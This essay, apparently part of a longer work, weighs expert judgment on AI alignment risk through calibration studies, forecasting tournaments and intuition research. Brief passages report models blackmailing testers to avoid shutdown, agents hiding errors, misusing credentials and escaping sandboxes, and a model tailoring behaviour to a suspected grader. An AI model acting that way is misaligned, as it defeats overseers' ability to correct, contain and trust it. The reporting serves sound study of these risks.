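Theoretical computer scientists have long studied how someone with little computing power can check the work of someone with a lot. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied this work to scalable oversight. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who won. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case until the dispute narrows to something small enough to check. In the mathematical version, a judge who checks a single answer can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which most specialists believe is much larger. But the theorem assumes debaters who never miss a flaw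 and a judge who never makes a mistake, and it doesn't show how far real people and AIs fall short of that.

Mathematicians can turn a vague worry into a provable statement. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, does this for instrumental convergence. In a simplified case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, staying on is the best choice three-quarters of the time. The result covers agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and Turner and colleagues warn that trained systems rarely do. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. Experiments are needed to check whether the proof's assumptions hold for a particular AI.

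Physicists are used to looking for simple laws in complicated systems. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, led a 2020 study that found such laws for language models. With enough data and computing power, the study's measure of a model's prediction error was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. Making a model ten times larger therefore cut the error by about 16%. These laws helped people predict how capable future models would be. There is no similar law for what a model will try to do, and skill at finding one kind of law doesn't show that the other exists.

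Philosophers are good at finding hidden premises and at separating questions that people confuse. Carlsmith did both when he split the argument for AI risk into six premises and asked what would count as solving alignment. But analysis can't reveal what a training run has done to a network. A philosopher who says that alignment is hard because values are complex still needs evidence about how well AI systems learn values.

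### An eminent outsider who did the work

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, became known for his work on the limits of quantum computers. In June 2022 he announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, and he stayed for two. He had long avoided alignment because he thought a science needs either experiments or clear mathematical questions, and alignment seemed to offer neither. He changed his mind when capable language models gave researchers something to experiment on.

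His best-known result there was a way to watermark a model's text, so that someone with a secret key can tell that an AI wrote it. A language model works out a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random. Aaronson replaced the random pick with one that only looks random. For each word i with probability pᵢ, the key and the last few words determine a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the system picks the word with the largest value of

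rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

This doesn't change how often the model uses each word. If the rᵢ behave like independent random numbers, the chance that word i's value is below x is x^(pᵢ), and the chance that all the other words' values are below x is x^(1 − pᵢ). The chance that word i wins is therefore

∫₀¹ pᵢ x^(pᵢ − 1) · x^(1 − pᵢ) dx = pᵢ

Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the chosen words have suspiciously high values of rᵢ. A colleague of Aaronson's built a working prototype. Aaronson was open about the scheme's main weakness, which is that a user can remove the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the text.

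The watermark is clever and other people can check it, but it helps against cheating students and propagandists, not against an AI with the wrong goals. Aaronson has recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged this work but really wanted a definition, in the language of complexity theory, of what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson had no answer. Like Alvarez, he contributed where his own tools applied, and after two years of full-time work he still couldn't solve the central problem with them.

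His views on alignment still deserve more weight than they did in 2021, because he has since encountered the arguments, tried to make progress and worked with people who could correct him. These reasons don't depend on his eminence, though it probably helped him get the invitation. Most famous scientists who comment on alignment haven't done anything similar.

### Specialists and selection

Alignment specialists have an obvious advantage in judging how hard alignment is, because they know the arguments and many of them run experiments on current models. But people who already expect alignment to be hard are more likely to choose the field, so agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than it looks.

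The philosophy of religion has the same problem. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers also have more reason to take up the subject, so few people would conclude that studying the arguments turns most philosophers into believers.

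Selection into a field can make a minority view the majority view among its specialists. Suppose a fifth of the people who examine the case for alignment being hard find it convincing, and those people are 25 times as likely as the rest to enter the field. Then 86% of specialists will be convinced, and a survey of them would show near-consensus even though four-fifths of the people who examined the case were unconvinced.

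In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, compared with medians of 5 to 10% among the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey. The questions differed, since the summit's covered every cause, not only AI. Some of the gap may reflect what the specialists know, and some may reflect who becomes a specialist or gets invited to such a summit, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes. The respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over and strongly towards spending more on the risk of people using AI to seize power, so they weren't simply exaggerating the danger the field is best known for.

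Selection also affects machine-learning researchers, because people who think advanced AI will be a disaster are less likely to spend their careers building it. We should therefore expect these researchers to be more hopeful than equally informed people outside the field. Each group also thinks the other lacks relevant knowledge. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Field found some support for both complaints, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning and the least worried knew less about alignment.

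Expertise is easier to demonstrate on narrow points. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to resist being turned off, and models have since blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. The tests were staged, but few machine-learning researchers were discussing the possibility in 2008. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting how hard it will be to align systems far more capable than people, and specialists who know the same arguments, such as Leike and Harms, still disagree about it.

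People who change their minds against the usual leaning of their field offer evidence that selection can't easily explain. Dalrymple, who funds safety research for a living, sharply cut his estimate of the chance of extinction. Hinton and Bengio became more worried about extinction after decades of building neural networks.

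## When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Hinton gives reasons to think that capable AI will resist control, but his 10 to 20% chance of extinction doesn't follow from them. LeCun's confidence that good standards will be enough also goes beyond his arguments. Both are relying partly on intuition, which needn't count against them. Chess masters often see the right move at once and work out the explanation later. But many people also have strong feelings about which shares will rise, and those feelings are mostly worthless. A listener who can't assess an expert's intuition directly can still ask whether the expert has had a chance to develop a good one.

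### Two conditions for skill

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started from opposing views of expert intuition. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine how it would play out, and act on it if they see no problem. Researchers who shared his approach studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but the researchers went through particular cases with them and identified warning signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature.

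In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

The two men compared notes, expecting to disagree. Instead, Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions that must both hold before an intuition can be skilled:

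- The environment is regular enough that signs the expert can observe go reliably with what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but better bets win more often, and players learn the result within minutes. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, regularity, because history is too complex to predict, and this is how they explain the poor results of Tetlock's experts.

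An expert's confidence doesn't show that their intuition deserves trust. People can't feel the difference between an intuition that comes from skill and one that doesn't, and their confidence depends more on whether their information fits together than on how good it is. So when a scientist sounds certain about alignment, that is very weak evidence that they are right.

Psychologists had long disagreed about whether experts have good judgment at all. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that the two sides had studied different experts. Those who found poor judgment had mostly looked at people who assess human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found skill had looked at fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein give his lists of professions:

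| Quality of judgment | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

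Physicists and mathematicians did well at tasks in their own fields, which may not make them good judges of AI alignment. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, how large a sample various studies needed. Their intuitive answers were poor, even though they knew how to calculate good ones. Judging alignment means predicting the behaviour of systems that change with every release, which is more like the work of the professions that did badly.

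### Kind and wicked environments

Practice can even make intuition worse. Early in the twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital became known for detecting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. He didn't wash his hands, so he was giving the patients typhoid, and his predictions always came true.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls an environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. It compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. Its main example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. If she hires only those who score above a cutoff, she never finds out how the others would have done. Alignment researchers have a similar gap in their experience, since nearly all of it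 comes from systems whose behaviour people can still check.

The manager may also give the people she hires excellent mentors. They will then do well whether or not the test picks good candidates, and she may wrongly credit the test. Developers risk the same mistake if they train a model to correct the faults their audits find. The next audit's results will look better, but they can't show whether the model has lost those faults or only learned to avoid what the auditors look for.

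Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a mild example of behaviour that depends on the test in *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI models do research. In about half of the 16 runs they reviewed from Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the model discussed a grader who might be checking its work, and it often chose the stricter reading of a rule to be safe. They found no such remarks in 16 runs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

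### Which alignment questions give feedback

An alignment researcher can meet the two conditions on one question and fail them on the next.

| Question | When the answer comes | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method reduce a fault that developers can measure? | Within weeks | A great deal |
| Will the fault return in the next model? | Within months | Some |
| Does a model behave as well in ordinary use as in tests? | Months later, if somebody notices a problem | Some, with many gaps |
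| Does the method work on systems more capable than their overseers? | Not yet | None |
| Will companies and governments react in time? | Over years | Little |

Someone who has run hundreds of training experiments has probably learned which fixes tend to work, so their hunch about the next experiment deserves some trust. But they can also just run that experiment. Listeners most need expert intuition on questions that are hard to test, where experts have had the least opportunity to develop it.

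Researchers can study the fourth question more easily by using a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than the weaker model, and an added technique brought it close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Experiments like this give real feedback about weak supervision, but they can't show whether a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 is a good model of people supervising a superintelligence, which might have reasons to mislead them.

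Hinton has had decades of clear feedback on how neural networks learn, but his estimate of the chance of extinction depends mostly on the last two questions in the table. He believed in neural networks when most of his colleagues didn't, which is some evidence of good long-range intuition. But it took decades to prove him right, so he got very little practice from it.

The conditions also apply to optimists. Nobody has had practice judging whether superhuman systems are manageable, and a long run of harmless products can't provide that practice.

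### What the incidents of 2026 add

OpenAI now publishes reports on its agents' misbehaviour, which gives outsiders more feedback than they used to have. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework. The six cases arose while OpenAI was training and evaluating unreleased models, and included agents hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

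These reports are useful evidence that agents sometimes do such things, but they provide slow feedback. OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical", yet it didn't discover or disclose them until months later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The reports are also incomplete, like the hiring manager's records. OpenAI can only publish misbehaviour that somebody noticed, and a list of 19 cases doesn't show how many thousands of tasks its agents completed without trouble.

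Tests before release give faster feedback. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Anyone at OpenAI who had expected the model to meet those standards learned they were wrong before the public could use it.

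This result gives neither optimists nor pessimists much reason to change their minds, because both would have expected roughly what happened. Optimists can say that the tests worked and the company acted on them, while pessimists can say that one of the world's leading developers tried to build a well-behaved model and failed, and that the tests may miss the next failure.

The same is true of the break-ins by agents. Constantin reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, while Hinton blames the agents, but under either explanation capable agents in weak sandboxes will sometimes get out. To test the two explanations, researchers could put the same agents in a well-built sandbox and record whether they still look for ways out when their task doesn't require it. They could also keep the sandbox the same and change the training. If a small change stopped the attempts and they didn't return in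 later models, Hinton's explanation would look less worrying. If agents kept finding new ways to try, better sandboxes would look like a temporary fix.

### Direct tests of researchers' intuition

A good AI researcher should have some sense of which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of ideas from published papers. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting around a model's safety training. Participants read descriptions that left out the results and predicted which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

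Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing. One topic was alignment, meaning methods for improving present models. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for older papers.

| | Correct, out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
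| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

Tossing a coin would get about half right. The figure for the best experts is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same pairs. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by guessing. Each one sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with an average of 69% for coin tosses, since five tosses split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 with probabilities of 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16.

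With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and the gap between them and the AI system could be luck. The pairs were also unusually hard. On the full set of 1,585, which covered other areas of AI too, the system was right 77% of the time, so the descriptions contain useful signs of which idea will win. This means the environment is at least partly regular, and the experts' trouble probably lies with the second condition. In a related set of experiments, researchers took 103 hours on average to carry out one idea, which is too slow for anyone to get through 6,000 examples.

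Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts a fairer chance by letting them learn as they worked. Their eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The participants decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The 24 human experts had research experience related to their task, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field.

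The measure was how much computing time a participant needed to reach a given score, so a model that took 20 hours where an expert took 40 would be twice as efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The experts varied widely, so relevant experience didn't guarantee good judgment even on these tasks. The strongest experts had a habit that Fable 5.1 mostly lacked. They checked their intuition by measuring how much the results varied between identical runs and ignoring any improvement smaller than that, which anybody can learn to do.

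Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks all came with fast, reliable scores, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two AI models kept only 49% and 40% of their efficiency. The drop could be chance because there were so few tasks, and they didn't try this on people. But we would expect such a drop if good experimental judgment depends on feedback, and much of alignment research has no fast, reliable score.

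In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. There was no right answer to compare with for work on risks from future systems, so they measured whether researchers agreed. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated 135 proposals written by Claude. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from a separate pair agreed 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals in pairs didn't raise this overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion.

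Greater confidence did go with greater agreement in this study, but people can agree and all be wrong. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so agreement may have been low because many were about equally good. Still, if specialists can hardly agree on which of two safety projects is better, it is hard to see how one of them could have a reliable intuition about how hard the whole problem is.

### Philosophers' judgments about moral cases

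Philosophers spend years thinking about imaginary cases, which is also how people have to think about superintelligence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether this practice makes philosophers' judgments steadier. They gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one dilemma, a person can save five people by switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the person can save the five only by pushing somebody in front of the trolley.

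The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it even changed which general moral principles they accepted afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording. Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as letting 400 die, but people tend to choose the safe option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths. The philosophers were as susceptible to this as other academics. Making them wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and those who called themselves experts on the issue did no better.

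Nobody can look up the right answer to a trolley problem, so philosophers get none of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. For the same reason, the experiments can't show which of the philosophers' answers were wrong. But if an answer changes with the order of the questions, something other than the case itself is affecting it. So a philosopher's feeling that a superintelligence would come to share our values deserves little weight. But the experiments didn't test how well philosophers argue. Readers can follow Chalmers's argument that nobody can learn anything from a perfectly sealed world for themselves, so it doesn't depend on his intuition.

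### Physicists and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and was the leading nuclear physicist of his time. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. Soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he thought of a way atoms might supply power. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can set off two more atoms, then four, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934.

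Rutherford's intuition was right about the methods he knew. Years of experiments had shown him that firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. But those experiments had given him no practice at predicting what an undiscovered process would do. Szilard didn't know of an element that could sustain a chain reaction either. He spent years looking among the wrong ones, until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938.

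Early in 1939 Szilard wanted the physicist Enrico Fermi to take the danger of a uranium bomb seriously. By Szilard's account, Fermi first responded "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Within weeks, Szilard's and Fermi's experiments in New York showed that splitting uranium releases enough extra neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. In December 1942 Fermi led the team that produced the first chain reaction.

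Fermi's ten per cent may have been a reasonable estimate, since things with a one in ten chance do sometimes happen, and judging the accuracy of such forecasts requires many of them. He also put a number on his doubt and then ran the experiment, which an expert can do even without relevant practice. Rabi's reply holds whatever the right number was, and it applies equally to Hinton's 10 to 20%.

People retell this story because the most eminent man in it was so quickly and completely wrong. That makes it a bad guide to how often eminent physicists misjudge their own field, and in hindsight one could just as easily pick a story with the opposite moral. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but in 1975 there were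 still no fusion power stations.

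## How well calibrated scientists and AI experts are

Calibration is the match between how likely a person says things are and how often they happen. Fermi would have been well calibrated if he had given a 10% chance to a hundred different things and about ten of them had happened. If scientists are well calibrated, a listener can take their numbers at face value even without following their reasoning.

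### Scoring a forecaster

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to score forecasts that come with probabilities. Count a claim as 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, subtract that from the probability the forecaster gave, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all the claims. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose a scientist makes ten claims, gives them all the same probability, and six turn out true:

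| Probability given to each claim | Penalty for each true claim | Penalty for each false claim | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 90%, the scientist did worse than somebody who shrugged and said 50% every time, even though most of the claims were true. If claims come true with frequency q and the forecaster says p, the average penalty is

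q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) term is 0.24 here whatever the scientist says. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for bad calibration. It is 0.09 for saying 90% and 0.01 for saying 50%, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If it rains on 26 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 26% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling which days will be wet. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.19. A better forecaster might say 90% on 20 of those days and see rain on 18, then say 10% on the other 80 and see rain on 8. That forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

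Nobody can score Hinton or LeCun like this yet, because neither has published a long series of numerical forecasts. Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of extinction is a single forecast that runs until 2054, and LeCun's reassurance doesn't include a number. The best evidence about their calibration is therefore how well calibrated other scientists are.

### Scientists in their own fields

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. A 1981 research review, summarized in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), found them quite well calibrated. People doing most other tasks were overconfident, more so on harder tasks, and training helped them only to a limited extent. Forecasters who predict tomorrow's rain find out tomorrow whether they were right, so they get the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

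People are most overconfident when they give extreme odds. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Answers at odds of 100 to 1 should have been correct 99% of the time, but only 73% were. At odds of a million to one or more, accuracy rose only to 90%. Most participants were happy to bet on their odds, and they lost a lot of money, which the experimenters gave back.

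Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement, so their calibration is easy to check once someone measures the same quantity more accurately. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked it in 1986 for constants such as the speed of light. If the stated uncertainties had been right, only about 2% of results should have missed by more than 2.3 standard deviations, but physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 299,792, so he missed by roughly four times his stated margin.

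Physicists can calculate how much repeated readings vary, but they have to judge how large an unnoticed fault in the apparatus might be, and they tend to underestimate it. Particle physicists have learned to allow for this by usually announcing a discovery only when the result lies at least five standard deviations from what they would expect if there were no new effect. That threshold would be far stricter than necessary if they could calculate every error.

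Slovic and colleagues also describe a 1976 study of engineers by Hynes and Vanmarcke. Seven internationally known specialists in soil and foundations predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But all seven were judging the same clay, and one odd feature of it could have misled them all, so the result is closer to one bad miss than to seven independent ones. AI researchers who learned their field by working on the same kinds of system could also all make the same mistake.

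The engineers' own profession has come to accept that its experts are systematically overconfident. *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a review of risk analysis in geotechnical engineering, lists this among their known errors. It also points out that most uncertainty about a building site comes from ignorance rather than chance, since the soil's properties are already fixed. The same is true of alignment. A scientist who gives a 30% chance that nobody can align a superintelligence is describing how little anyone knows, which is a legitimate use of probability.

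Another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe suggests one source of the overconfidence. They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". In one version they left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The share that people assigned to "other" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as bad at noticing the gap. If AI researchers are like mechanics, they will underestimate how much their own lists leave out. This would make them too optimistic if they have an answer to every way they've listed that alignment could fail, and too pessimistic if they have found a flaw in every solution they've listed.

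Overconfidence is harder to correct for than to detect. In a classic experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, true values fell outside people's 50% ranges twice as often as inside them. Someone who knows this may already have widened their range, and widening it again could make it too wide. To avoid this, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) that people first write down the range that comes naturally, then make it about one and a half times as wide, working in ratios if the quantity has to be positive.

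A listener could apply the same correction to a scientist's estimate that superhuman AI is five to twenty years away. The geometric mean of that range is ten years, and each end is a factor of 2 from it. Raising 2 to the power of 1.5 gives 2.8, so the corrected range is about 3.5 to 28 years. This is only a rule of thumb, since Alpert and Raiffa found that results varied a lot between people and questions. When Gelman tried his method on a football player's career statistics, the true number was already inside his first range.

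### Forecasts of AI from before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more direct test, because many of its questions were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts but usually don't specialise in the subject. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

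By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
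| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

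Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so they can't necessarily replace experts on other kinds of questions. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

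The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. Grace and colleagues report that its AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while its superforecasters gave 0.38%. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their concern about such risks were all close to zero.

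Perhaps this disappointing result means that skill at short-term forecasting doesn't carry over. Or perhaps the 38 questions were a poor test, since they covered hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI, and none of the published AI results concerned whether systems do what people intend. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find.

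The Brier score is also bad at telling small probabilities apart. For the olympiad gold, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets a penalty of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, though the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the penalty will be 0.0009 for a forecast of 3% and about 0.00001 for one of 0.38%. Nobody could tell from such a difference which forecaster had better judgment. To check whether someone's 1% forecasts should have been 0.1%, we would need hundreds of them, and nobody has hundreds of forecasts about separate catastrophes.

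### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey shows that AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. About half the respondents got a list of probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach each one. The rest got a list of years and estimated the probability for each. For AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years when respondents estimated years and in 34 years when they estimated probabilities. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so the two groups' real beliefs should have been about the same.

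The gap was even larger between two questions about nearly the same event. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047, but the date was 2116 for all human occupations. Occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Different people answered each question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two dates can't both be well calibrated.

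The forecasts also moved quickly. In little more than a year, the date for all tasks came forward by 13 years, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, and the date for all occupations came forward by 48 years. A large change after ChatGPT was reasonable, since people should change their minds when something surprises them. But it shows that the 2022 date was a poor guide for planning, even though 738 specialists had contributed to the survey.

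The same survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 narrower tasks. For all but six, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance within ten years. The six exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting its progress.

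If the wording of a question can double how long researchers expect AI to take to overtake people, it can presumably also shift their estimates of the risk of extinction. So a journalist who reports that a scientist gives AI "a 10% chance" of ending humanity should also report the question the scientist was asked.

### Recent forecasts by experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses more precise questions and returns to some of them later. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

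One of LEAP's questions uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models software tasks, records how long each would take a human expert, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP began a survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

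On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that experts expected by the end of December had happened within three weeks. The result already exceeds the public's forecast. The experts' forecast could still be right, but only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year. Developers have released stronger models since.

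The median expert also thought the record would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the May figure, so the record would reach it in autumn 2027 even if it doubled only once a year.

Forecasters can do much better over a single year, at least when they have a trend to extend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, helped score the forecasts of 421 people who predicted what would happen in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, but usually not much. Three-quarters thought that if AI became better than people at everything, there was more than a 10% chance it would lead to something like extinction.

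| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
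| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

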